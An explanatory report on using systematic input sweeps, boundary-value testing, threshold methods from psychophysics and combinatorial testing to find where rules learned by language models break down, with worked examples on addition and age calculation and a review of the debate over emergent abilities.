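# Finding the hidden limits of rules learned by language models through systematic input sweeps

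## Learned rules, their limits and explanations drawn from examples

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that engineers train neural networks on data rather than program rules into them. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the training text. The trained network still often appears to follow rules. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, tends to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with numbers above 11, and it shifts its predictions upward when the start year is later.

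A learned rule is a regularity in a model's output that can be stated as a function of the input, such as "predict a later year than the start year". This definition leaves open how the model produces the output, and a model can reach right answers by the wrong procedure. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, gave the open model Qwen3-32B an explicit digit-by-digit method for adding two numbers and asked it to write out every step. On five-digit numbers it got 90 of 100 sums right, but its written steps followed the method correctly in only 24 of those 90.

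A learned rule may also stop applying at some point. To find where, researchers vary a parameter and record a response, such as the total probability on later years. In this report, a parameter is always a quantity in the prompt, such as the start year. A boundary is a parameter value at which the response changes from one regime to another. With several parameters, the boundary is a curve. A cutoff is a boundary where the change happens within one or a few steps of the values tried.

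### Two rules that part at 100

Take an invented model that answers prompts of the form "a+b=", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 99. It may have learned plain addition. Or it may have learned wraparound addition, which drops the hundred:

$$\text{wrap}(a,b) = \begin{cases} a+b & \text{if } a+b < 100 \\ a+b-100 & \text{if } a+b \geq 100 \end{cases}$$

| Prompt | Plain addition | Wraparound addition |
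|---|---|---|
| 36+59= | 95 | 95 |
| 47+52= | 99 | 99 |
| 47+53= | 100 | 0 |
| 68+57= | 125 | 25 |

A researcher who keeps both numbers below 50 can run all 2,500 such prompts and see a perfect score, yet have no evidence about which of the rules the model follows, because the largest sum in that block is 98. Holding a at 47 and varying b from 0 to 99 distinguishes the rules, because the answers fit both up to b = 52 but only one from b = 53 on. If both numbers vary, the boundary is the line a + b = 100.

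Wraparound addition is easy to detect because it differs from plain addition on 4,950 of the 10,000 possible prompts. A random sample of ten prompts would miss the difference only about once in a thousand tries. If the model instead added correctly except when a is 57, the error would affect only 100 prompts, and a random sample of fifty would miss all of them about three times in five.

The philosopher Saul Kripke posed this puzzle in 1982, writing about Wittgenstein. He imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. That person's past sums fit "plus", but they fit "quus" equally well, where quus equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. Nothing in those sums makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68+57. Barman and colleagues apply the argument to language models, with the finite training data in place of the past sums.

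Unlike Kripke's sceptic, a researcher can test a model on 68+57 repeatedly and check its answers on any finite set of prompts. Part of the sceptical worry remains because that set is always finite. A perfect record up to 99 is compatible with any answer at 100. Barman and colleagues make this objection to benchmarks presented as tests of generalisation, since success on further cases only extends the finite set.

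Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that perform about equally well on the training distribution. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently off-distribution (on inputs outside the range or kind of the training data). *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data while still making different predictions off-distribution. A held-out test set, the usual safeguard, does not help because it comes from the same distribution as the training set. If nearly all the sums in the training text are below 100, plain and wraparound addition will both pass the test, and the choice between them has to depend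 on something other than the data.

### From a prompt to a probability

Almost all current language models are transformers, which have two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers process the information at each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

1. The model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each.
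2. An attention layer lets each position collect information from earlier positions. In the prompt about the war, the final position can pick up the "11" in this way.
3. An MLP layer takes the vector at each position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Attention and MLP layers alternate, dozens of times in a large model.
4. At the last position the model turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary.
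5. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) writes the outcome as $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{0:t-1})$, the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to token $x_t$ given all the text before it. Because softmax preserves the order of the logits, the boundary where one of two competing tokens becomes more probable than the other is the point where their logits cross, even if both logits change smoothly.

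The MLP layers consist of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A neuron's output is easy to compute but often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

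Interpretability researchers therefore look for features: directions or units inside the model that are active on a recognisable class of inputs. The common way to find them is to train a second network with a great many units and a penalty that keeps most of them at zero on any given token. A transcoder is a network of this kind that imitates an MLP layer. It reads what the layer reads and tries to reproduce what the layer writes, but by way of sparse features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to all the MLP outputs from that layer on. The feature activations at layer ℓ are

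$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the model's internal vector, $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ holds the transcoder's own trained numbers, and JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. The imitation is imperfect. With the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer research model in place of the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the cases.

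Transcoders may not be strictly necessary, and some features may just be neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, another dictionary method.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour, or so its discoverers say. The idea goes back to image models and to Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Zoom In*, in 2020. To test a proposed circuit C, researchers disable everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the score

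$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the logit gap between the right answer and a wrong one, G is the whole model and ∅ is the model with the circuit's components disabled too. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Researchers define a behaviour such as "addition" or "tracking which object is in which box" by writing a few hundred prompts rather than by specifying it formally, and the circuit they find explains those prompts. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other variants of the same task. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only and 7 in neither. In one task, the prompt lists objects and boxes and then asks what a certain box contains. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object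 scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, and transfer weakened steadily with distance in between. This is close to a small sweep over list position.

### Three ways to explain from examples

Example-based attribution means explaining a behaviour from individual cases, which can be a prompt, a set of texts that activate a feature, or documents from the training data.

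An attribution graph shows which features led to a model's output on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one by running the prompt, replacing the MLPs with transcoder features, and adding correction terms so that the modified copy's output matches the model's exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and the edge from feature s to feature t has strength $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activation of s times a weight. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues obtained a graph that runs from Dallas features to Texas features and then to features that promote "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in the model itself, it answered "Sacramento".

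This is strong evidence about one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as only "locally valid" and compare the corrected copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate further away. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), whose graphs connect pieces of the weights instead of transcoder features, likewise warns that the edge values depend on the datapoint. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs and report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

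Suppose the invented model uses wraparound addition and some feature drops the hundred. This feature is inactive on 36+59, and attribution graphs display only active features by default. So the graph for 36+59 could be correct in every detail and still not show the boundary.

Researchers use top-activating examples to find out what kind of text switches a feature on. They run the model over a large corpus, record the feature's activation at every token, and read the passages with the highest activations. A person or another language model then writes a label. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, see a "locality bias" in this practice, because it assumes that the token on which a feature fires and the feature's immediate effect are enough to describe it. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers.

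A feature can also look specialised merely because one kind of input was common in the corpus, a problem Ameisen and colleagues encountered with addition features. A limit that lies among rare inputs may never appear near the top of the list.

Training-data attribution turns from the model's insides to its history: which training documents, if someone removed them and retrained the model, would change this output? Retraining once per document is far too expensive, so most methods approximate. The classic approximation, the influence function, scores a training example z against an output z′ by

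$$I(z,z') = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

L is the model's loss (its prediction error), the gradients ∇ give the direction of the weight change that alters this loss fastest, and H describes the curvature of the loss over the training data. Roughly, z scores high if the weight changes that help the model predict z also help it predict z′.

Two recent tests with known answers suggest caution about tracing what a model learned to particular training examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical pattern or fact, and checked whether those sentences received high influence scores. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues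 (2026) taught a model fictitious rules, such as one that sends vehicles to a certain queue depending on whether they have stalled. No standard gradient-based method recovered more than 32% of the documents that had taught such a rule, while BM25, a plain word-matching search, did well. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods, so part of the failure came from fixable details.

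But even a perfect list of documents would show only where a rule came from. If the hypothetical model learned from sums below 100, an ideal method would return those sums whether the model learned plain or wraparound addition.

### Asking where an explanation holds

To find the inputs for which an explanation holds, a researcher can run an input sweep, which fixes a template, varies one or two parameters over every value on a chosen grid, and records the response at each point. The response can be the model's output or the activation of a feature from an attribution graph, so sweeps and graphs combine easily. For the prompt about the war, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* selects features from the graph for the year 1711 alone and then measures their activations across about a hundred start years. Ameisen and colleagues did the same for addition with operand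 plots, grids that show a feature's activation for every pair of numbers up to 99.

A sweep covers only one template over one range, and by itself it doesn't reveal a mechanism. Experiments are needed to test whether sweeps expose limits that graphs, top-activating texts and training documents leave hidden. Arithmetic and dates are good places to start because the right answer is never in doubt. This question matters most for safety, because a developer may have seen a model refuse a dangerous request at every age, date or quantity on a test list, but users will enter other values after release. How much the boundaries found by sweeps help predict the model's responses to those values is still an open question.

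## Choosing what to vary and how finely

An input sweep begins with a guess about the rule a model has learned. A few choices then determine whether the sweep can find where the rule stops applying. Suppose a chatbot has to tell adults from minors, and a researcher wants to know whether the model behind it works out ages correctly.

1. State the suspected rule as a function of the input. Here it is "answer Yes if the person has turned 18 by the stated date, otherwise No".
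2. Write a template: "Maria lives in England and was born in [year]. Is she legally an adult on 15 June 2026? Answer Yes or No."
3. Choose the parameter, here the birth year.
4. Keep everything else fixed, including the name, the country, the stated date and the model's settings.
5. Choose the grid, say every year from 1926 to 2025.
6. Choose the response. The probability of "Yes" is more informative than the bare answer, because it can start to fall before the answer flips.
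7. Repeat the sweep with other templates, for example with another name or another way of writing the date.

The template leaves out the number 18 because a model may repeat a cutoff that appears in its prompt. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested language models as code reviewers that had to report a probability. When the prompt included a decision threshold, a Mistral model reported exactly that number in 37 of 80 clear-cut cases, compared with none of 80 when the prompt left it out. Grok and GPT/Codex never did this in clear-cut cases.

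The year sweep is too coarse. Everyone born in 2007 or earlier is an adult on 15 June 2026, and nobody born in 2009 or later is. The prompt has no right answer for 2008, because it depends on the birthday. A model could get the other 99 years right without considering birthdays. So the researcher changes the template to "was born on [date]" and tests all 366 days of 2008. The correct answer changes between 15 and 16 June, but other rules would put the boundary elsewhere.

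| Rule the invented model might follow | Last birth date answered "Yes" | Wrong answers in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the full dates | 15 June 2008 | 0 |
| Compare year and month, ignore the day | 30 June 2008 | 15 |
| Subtract the years | 31 December 2008 | 199 |

These rules give the same answer for every birth date outside 2008. Even within 2008, a researcher who tries only the first of each month can't tell the full-date rule from the month rule, because both switch to "No" between 1 June and 1 July. Trying the 20th of each month would distinguish them.

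### The odds of missing a failure

Suppose a rule fails on 3 of 100 possible values. Twenty random examples, with repeats allowed, miss all three with probability

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

Drawing 20 different values raises the chance of hitting a failure only slightly, to 0.51. Reaching a 95% chance takes 99 random draws with repeats. A full grid uses only one more prompt than that and always finds a failure.

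A grid with gaps can do better or worse than random draws, depending on how the failing values are spaced. If the three failing values are adjacent, a grid with step 10 and a random start hits one of them 30% of the time, against 26% for ten random draws. In general, a grid with step s hits a band of w adjacent values with probability w/s, or always if s is no larger than w. But if the failures are at 7, 37 and 67, the step-10 grid finds them only when it starts at 7, which is 10% of the time. Ten is a poor step for numbers written in base ten, because every grid point ends in the same digit. A step of 7 or 9 would cover all the final digits.

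In the age example, the month rule gives wrong answers for the 15 birth dates from 16 to 30 June. Testing every seventh birth date will always include some of these, whereas a random sample of 20 birthdays from 2008 would miss them all 43% of the time.

A narrower failure could affect only one date. For example, the model might compare full dates correctly but answer "No" for someone born on 29 February, perhaps because 2026 has no such day. Only a grid that includes that date will show the error. When each prompt needs a single short answer, testing all 366 dates takes little compute, so there is little reason to skip any. Skipping values becomes necessary when each run is long, when the researcher has to sample many answers per prompt, or when several parameters vary at once.

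### Expected and actual boundaries in software

Software testers have long used boundary-value analysis to choose a few values well. They divide the inputs into ranges within which the program should behave the same, then test at the edges. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes the common version, which is to test each boundary and the smallest possible unit on either side. If a system admits employees from 9 am to 5 pm and stores time in minutes after midnight, the values to try are 539, 540 and 541 around 9 am, 1019, 1020 and 1021 around 5 pm, and the extremes 0 and 1440.

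Testing values at the edges of a range is useful because programmers make mistakes there. In one of the guide's examples, a cash machine should allow withdrawals up to $300, but the code checks for "less than 300" instead of "less than or equal to 300". Testing $300 exposes the error, while testing $305 misses it. Kuhn and colleagues also warn against picking evenly spaced values for a capacity, such as 0, 10,000 and 20,000, because these are likely to miss cases that depend on the system's requirements.

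For the age question, the method recommends testing 14, 15 and 16 June 2008. Those three prompts would expose both the month rule and the year-subtraction rule, which get 16 June wrong. They would miss the lapse on 29 February, because the legal definition of an adult gives no reason to test that date.

Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, distinguish expected boundaries, which follow from a specification, from actual boundaries, which come from the program as written. Testing checks whether the two match. When the specification is incomplete or missing, testers have to explore the program to find its actual boundaries. Language models are an extreme case because no document lists the places where a model's learned rule changes, even when there is an expected boundary, such as the legal age of adulthood.

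To find candidates, Dobslaw and colleagues use a "program derivative", the change in output divided by the change in input:

$$\frac{d_{\text{out}}(P(x_1), P(x_2))}{d_{\text{in}}(x_1, x_2)}$$

where P(x) is the program's output on input x and each d is a measure of distance. The same ratio works for a sweep. If the probability of "Yes" drops from 0.95 for a birth date of 15 June to 0.10 for 16 June, the ratio is 0.85 per day. The same drop spread evenly over 30 days gives about 0.03 per day.

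Dobslaw and colleagues also used dates as their test case. The date library of the programming language Julia has a function that returns the latest valid date, which falls in a year with fifteen digits. They found that the library accepted the next day too. When they increased the year instead and entered 31 as the day, the library raised no error but returned a date with 28 as the day. Its actual limits differed from the stated ones even though it was heavily used and well tested.

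Exploration of this kind has no natural stopping point. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) compared a search that picks random points and explores their neighbourhoods with an alternative strategy. The neighbourhood search found more boundary candidates, but they were less varied, even with more running time. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to judge how complete any such set of boundaries is.

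Researchers have since applied boundary testing to neural networks. Abdellatif (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, mixes features of images to find inputs close to an image classifier's decision boundary. Images have no obvious order, so much of the work is deciding which direction to move in. Sweeping years, ages or operands is much simpler because they are already ordered.

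Language models can suggest edge cases, but they are known to miss many. *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs* (2025) studies this approach for ordinary software. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), tests written by language models covered only 24% of the boundaries involving negative numbers, 35% of those involving null values (missing data) and 39% of those involving empty ones. The models tended to choose ordinary inputs. A researcher who uses only model-written values in the grid would therefore tend to skip the unusual values that a sweep is meant to test.

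### Thresholds, staircases and bisection

Psychophysics, which measures how perception depends on physical quantities, has dealt with a similar problem since Gustav Fechner founded the field in 1860. A listener hears tones of different loudness and reports which are audible. Near the threshold the same tone is sometimes audible and sometimes not, so the result is a curve, the psychometric function. A common form is

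$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where x is the loudness, Φ is the S-shaped cumulative normal curve, μ is the level at which half the answers are "yes", and σ measures how gradually the answers change. Both numbers carry over to sweeps. The boundary lies at μ, and it is a cutoff if σ is no more than a few grid steps.

*Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) sets out the standard ways to estimate such a curve. In the method of constants, from which the uniform grid derives, the experimenter chooses the levels beforehand, presents each many times in random order and fits a curve. The method covers a wide range, so the experimenter can check whether the assumed curve fits, but it places many observations far from the threshold. Lab notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a similar trade-off, in which the levels have to bracket the true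 value but the wide range this requires wastes a considerable part of the testing effort.

The staircase method needs fewer trials. The experimenter lowers the level by one step after each "yes" and raises it by one step after each "no", so most trials fall close to the threshold. Levitt recommends continuing until the direction has reversed at least six or eight times, and starting with large steps if little is known about where the threshold is. Later methods calculate each new level. The review *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* traces them from the staircase to QUEST, which places every trial at the current best estimate of the threshold, and then to methods for stimuli that vary in two dimensions.

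Levitt calculates that observations at μ are best for locating the boundary, and that observations about 1.57σ to either side of μ are best for measuring its sharpness. Placing them σ to either side keeps roughly 70% of the best possible precision for both estimates.

If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, bisection is even faster. The researcher checks the two ends of the range, tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the answer changes, and repeats. Each query halves the range, so 1,000 values take about 10 queries. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) describes this as learning a threshold function on a line, and says that no method needs less information when the answers contain no errors.

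For someone born in 2008, 1 January gives "Yes" and 31 December gives "No". If the model compares full dates, the search tests the midpoints 1 July (No), 1 April (Yes), 16 May (Yes), 8 June (Yes) and 19 June (No), and four more tests place the boundary between 15 and 16 June. If the model follows the month rule, it answers "Yes" for 19 June, and the search places the boundary between 30 June and 1 July.

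Bisection works like this only if the response changes once. Levitt lists four assumptions behind the usual threshold procedures but calls only one essential for the up-down method, which is that the share of positive responses rises or falls steadily with the stimulus, at least in the region tested. Some of the other assumptions are easier to meet with a model than with a person. A listener may tire or guess how the experimenter is choosing the next tone, but a model with fixed weights that gets each prompt in a fresh context does neither. However, the researcher is often trying to find out whether the model's response changes only once. The invented lapse on 29 February adds two more changes, and bisection misses them without any sign of a problem.

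A compromise is to run a coarse grid first, then fill in the gaps where the response changes. Testing every tenth day of 2008, starting on 1 January, takes 37 prompts. Nine more cover the days between the last "Yes" and the first "No".

| Method, for a model that compares full dates but fails on 29 February | Prompts | Locates the June boundary | Finds the lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random birthdays | 20 | To within a few weeks | 5% of the time |
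| Bisection, including both ends | 11 | Exactly | No |
| Every tenth day, then fill in | 46 | Exactly | No |
| Every day | 366 | Exactly | Yes |

Bisection is less efficient when the model's answers are random. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) covers the case where the chance of a "yes" rises steadily along the range, so that answers are least reliable near the boundary, as when toxicologists estimate the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Repeating each query helps but takes many runs. For 1,000 values, a target of 50%, a tolerance of ten percentage points and a 5% risk of error, the paper's formula gives well over a thousand runs, more than one pass over the whole grid. With an open model, a researcher can avoid many of these runs by reading the probability of "Yes" directly.

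### Psychophysics with language models

Several groups now apply these methods to language models. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) presents a test pipeline in which models estimate lengths, locations, distances and durations. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) examines how finely models distinguish numbers. Weber's law, from human psychophysics, holds that the smallest noticeable difference between two quantities is proportional to their size.

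In Cacioli's main task, a model had to choose the larger of two quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama-3-8B was right 75% of the time when the larger quantity was 5% larger, and 89% when it was three times as large. From the full data, Cacioli estimated that Llama needs a difference of about 20%, which is within the human range, although the confidence interval ran from 4% to 36%. Mistral-7B needed a difference of about 53%, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio. A threshold measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to another, even one of similar size.

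Cacioli also examined the models' internal representations of 26 numbers: 1 to 10, then 15, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000. These were enough to measure the overall trend, because distances between the representations closely followed the logarithm of the numbers, and a smooth curve needs few points. The same grid would be nearly useless for finding a cutoff at, say, 437, because it includes no numbers between 300 and 500.

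Repeated trials need to vary the input, because a model gives identical logits for identical inputs, apart from any randomness that its operators add, whereas a person perceives the same picture slightly differently each time. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, therefore showed multimodal models many different images at each level of difficulty, keeping the relevant quantity fixed and varying irrelevant details such as the exact position of the shapes. In a text sweep, different templates serve the same purpose. If the boundary stays in place when the name and the wording change, it probably belongs to the rule and not to one sentence.

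In that study's size-comparison task, Qwen 2.5 7B's choices changed steadily with the evidence, but its boundary was off-centre, with a bias against the answer "BELOW". Where the evidence supported both answers equally, the fitted curve gave only a 12.5% chance of "BELOW".

It is unclear how many templates are enough. Cacioli used five carrier sentences and found that the geometry of the representations hardly differed between them. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) used 50 rewordings of one income-prediction task to check whether Llama 3.3 70B had a consistent boundary. Without a consistent boundary, it makes little sense to ask for the smallest change to a person's details that would flip the prediction. Five templates might be enough to show that a boundary moves, but seeing no movement across five is weak evidence that it never does.

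### Several parameters at once

With n parameters of v values each, a full grid has $v^n$ points. For the age question, pairing every stated date in 2026 with every birth date in 2008 takes 365 × 366 = 133,590 prompts. The expected boundary is a diagonal line across this grid, and most of the prompts lie far from it. Bisecting over birth dates separately for each stated date would take about 3,300 prompts, if the answer changes only once for each stated date.

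Simulation researchers face the same difficulty with models that jump from one regime to another. Methods that fit a smooth curve to the response perform badly because of the jump. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) treats the problem as classification instead. The method labels each run by its regime, fits a separating surface with a support vector machine (a standard classifier), and places the next runs near that surface, favouring areas with few runs so far. This should suit cutoffs in language models, but because the method refines boundaries that existing runs suggest, it can miss a small region of failures far from the surface.

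Covering arrays reduce the number of tests in a different way, by including every combination of values for any t parameters rather than for all the parameters at once. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* defines a covering array as a table with one row per test and one column per parameter, in which any t columns contain all $v^t$ combinations of values at least once, where $v$ is the number of values each parameter can take. Finding the smallest such table is computationally hard, so practical tools produce tables that are nearly the smallest.

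Kuhn and colleagues give the example of ten on/off settings, which have 1,024 combinations, though 13 tests are enough to cover every combination of any three settings. For a panel with 34 switches and 17 billion possible positions, 33 tests cover all three-way combinations and 85 cover all four-way ones. For $n$ parameters with $v$ values each, the number of tests needed to cover all $t$-way combinations grows roughly as $v^t \log n$, so adding parameters requires few extra tests.

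Adding values requires many more tests, though, which limits the method's use for sweeps. Kuhn and colleagues advise at most 8 to 10 values per parameter, which rules out a grid of 366 days. The guarantee also depends on what the researcher counts as a parameter. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, points out that if the image variant and the text variant are the only two factors, covering all pairs means running every combination. Splitting each variant into a type of change and a level of severity allows a smaller array, but that array only guarantees coverage of simpler interactions.

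The case for small t rests on experience with ordinary software. Kuhn and colleagues report that in a NASA database application, 67% of the failures needed only one parameter value to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and 98% needed at most three. Even so, they warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests deep-learning systems under combined image distortions, notes that combinatorial testing assumes most failures need only a few interacting factors. That assumption may not hold for a neural network, because nobody wrote its rules as a short series of conditions.

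Researchers can check for interactions directly. *MedDialBench* (2026) measures how well language models diagnose simulated patients who behave in various unhelpful ways, in 17 configurations. It compares the accuracy under two behaviours together with what independent effects would predict:

$$\frac{\text{Acc}_{AB} \times \text{Acc}_{\text{baseline}}}{\text{Acc}_A \times \text{Acc}_B}$$

In a hypothetical example, accuracy is 90% normally, 80% with behaviour A and 70% with behaviour B. If the two effects are independent, accuracy with both should be about 62%. If it is actually 50%, the ratio of observed to expected accuracy is 0.80, so the combination lowers accuracy more than the separate tests suggest.

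For sweeps, a sensible division of labour is to keep a dense grid for the parameter under suspicion and use a covering array for its surroundings. With two names, two date formats and two questions, the age example has eight possible templates. Four of them cover every pair of choices:

| Name | Stated date | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | 15 June 2026 | Is she legally an adult? |
| Maria | 15/06/2026 | Is she legally a minor? |
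| John | 15 June 2026 | Is he legally a minor? |
| John | 15/06/2026 | Is he legally an adult? |

Running all 366 birth dates through these templates takes 1,464 prompts instead of 2,928. This smaller set would miss a failure that appears only when John, the numeric date and the word "minor" occur together.

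## Telling a real cutoff from a measurement artefact

A sweep produces a response curve, which plots the response at each value of the parameter. An abrupt change in the curve may mean a learned rule has stopped applying, but it may also come from the scoring, the way the tokeniser splits numbers, or chance. A researcher needs to know how abrupt the change is before looking for its cause.

### Two measures for year prediction

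In the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit ending above 32 is valid. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, scored GPT-2 Small's predictions in two ways. Let YY be the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ the probability of the ending y. The probability difference is the probability on valid endings minus the probability on invalid ones:

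$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y \; - \sum_{y \leq YY} p_y$$

Cutoff sharpness compares the endings on either side of the start year:

$$p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

Both measures range from −1 to 1. Cutoff sharpness tests whether the prediction depends on the start year. A model that always answered "99" would score 1 on probability difference for every start year up to 98, but 0 on cutoff sharpness for every start year below 98.

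Cutoff sharpness can be low even when the boundary is clear. Suppose the start year is 1741 and a model spreads its probability evenly over the 58 endings from 42 to 99, with nothing on the rest. The boundary is as clean as possible, but the cutoff sharpness is only 1/58, or about 0.017, because each valid ending gets so little probability. GPT-2's average of 6% is therefore compatible with a clearly visible cutoff.

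### The width of a gradual boundary

These two measures describe the spread of answers to one prompt. Many sweeps record a single number per prompt instead, such as the probability of "Yes", and a logistic curve is a convenient description of how it changes:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(x - x_0)}}$$

Here $x_0$ is the value at which the probability is one half, and $s$ is the steepness. If "Yes" and "No" are the only likely tokens, softmax makes the probability of "Yes" a logistic function of the gap between their logits. A gap that grows by $s$ at every grid step produces this curve, so an S-shape is not evidence of a special mechanism at the boundary.

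To find the width of the change, rearrange the formula:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s(x - x_0)$$

At p = 0.9 the left side is ln 9, and at p = 0.1 it is −ln 9. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$x_{0.9} - x_{0.1} = \frac{2 \ln 9}{s} \approx \frac{4.4}{s}$$

The change takes one grid step when s = 4.4, which makes it a cutoff, and almost nine when s = 0.5. The table shows the gradual case (s = 0.5, $x_0$ = 50.5) scored in two common ways.

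| Value | Probability of "Yes" | Most probable answer | Pass mark: 80% "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.01 | No | Fail |
| 46 | 0.10 | No | Fail |
| 50 | 0.44 | No | Fail |
| 51 | 0.56 | Yes | Fail |
| 53 | 0.78 | Yes | Fail |
| 54 | 0.85 | Yes | Pass |
| 59 | 0.99 | Yes | Pass |

Greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token, turns this slope into a sudden jump between 50 and 51, although the probability rises by only 12 percentage points there. The pass mark produces an equally sharp jump between 53 and 54. A low sampling temperature has nearly the same effect as greedy decoding. Temperature T divides every logit, so the steepness becomes s/T, and at T = 0.1 the nine-step slope narrows to less than one step.

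Anyone who uses the model with greedy decoding does get "No" at 50 and "Yes" at 51, so the step is real for them, but it is not evidence of an abrupt change inside the model. The control is to record the probability itself, or to estimate it from many samples at T = 1 if the provider returns only text. Moving the pass mark is an easier check. In this example, raising it from 10% to 90% moves the step by about nine values, whereas a one-step cutoff would hardly move.

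### The 2023 dispute over sudden abilities

The same issue arose in a well-known debate about AI progress. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near chance over a range of model sizes and then rose sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability $p^L$, while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p).

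| Chance of getting one token right | Five-token answer fully right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

The model improves steadily by the measure in the last column, but its exact-match score barely changes and then surges. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by the number of token edits needed to correct them, the scores improved smoothly instead of jumping. With larger test sets, they also found that the smaller models had been above chance all along. Smaller tests had missed this because a test with n questions can't measure accuracies below 1/n. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or a metric that checks whether the model gives the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability.

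Later replies have narrowed the argument without overturning it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that counting token edits is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9724, the answer 2724 is one edit away but off by 7000.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their training loss instead of their size. On the exam benchmark MMLU, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the correct choice began to rise at about the same point, so the threshold also appears with a continuous metric. The Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, is weaker evidence for a threshold because it fell both before and after that point.

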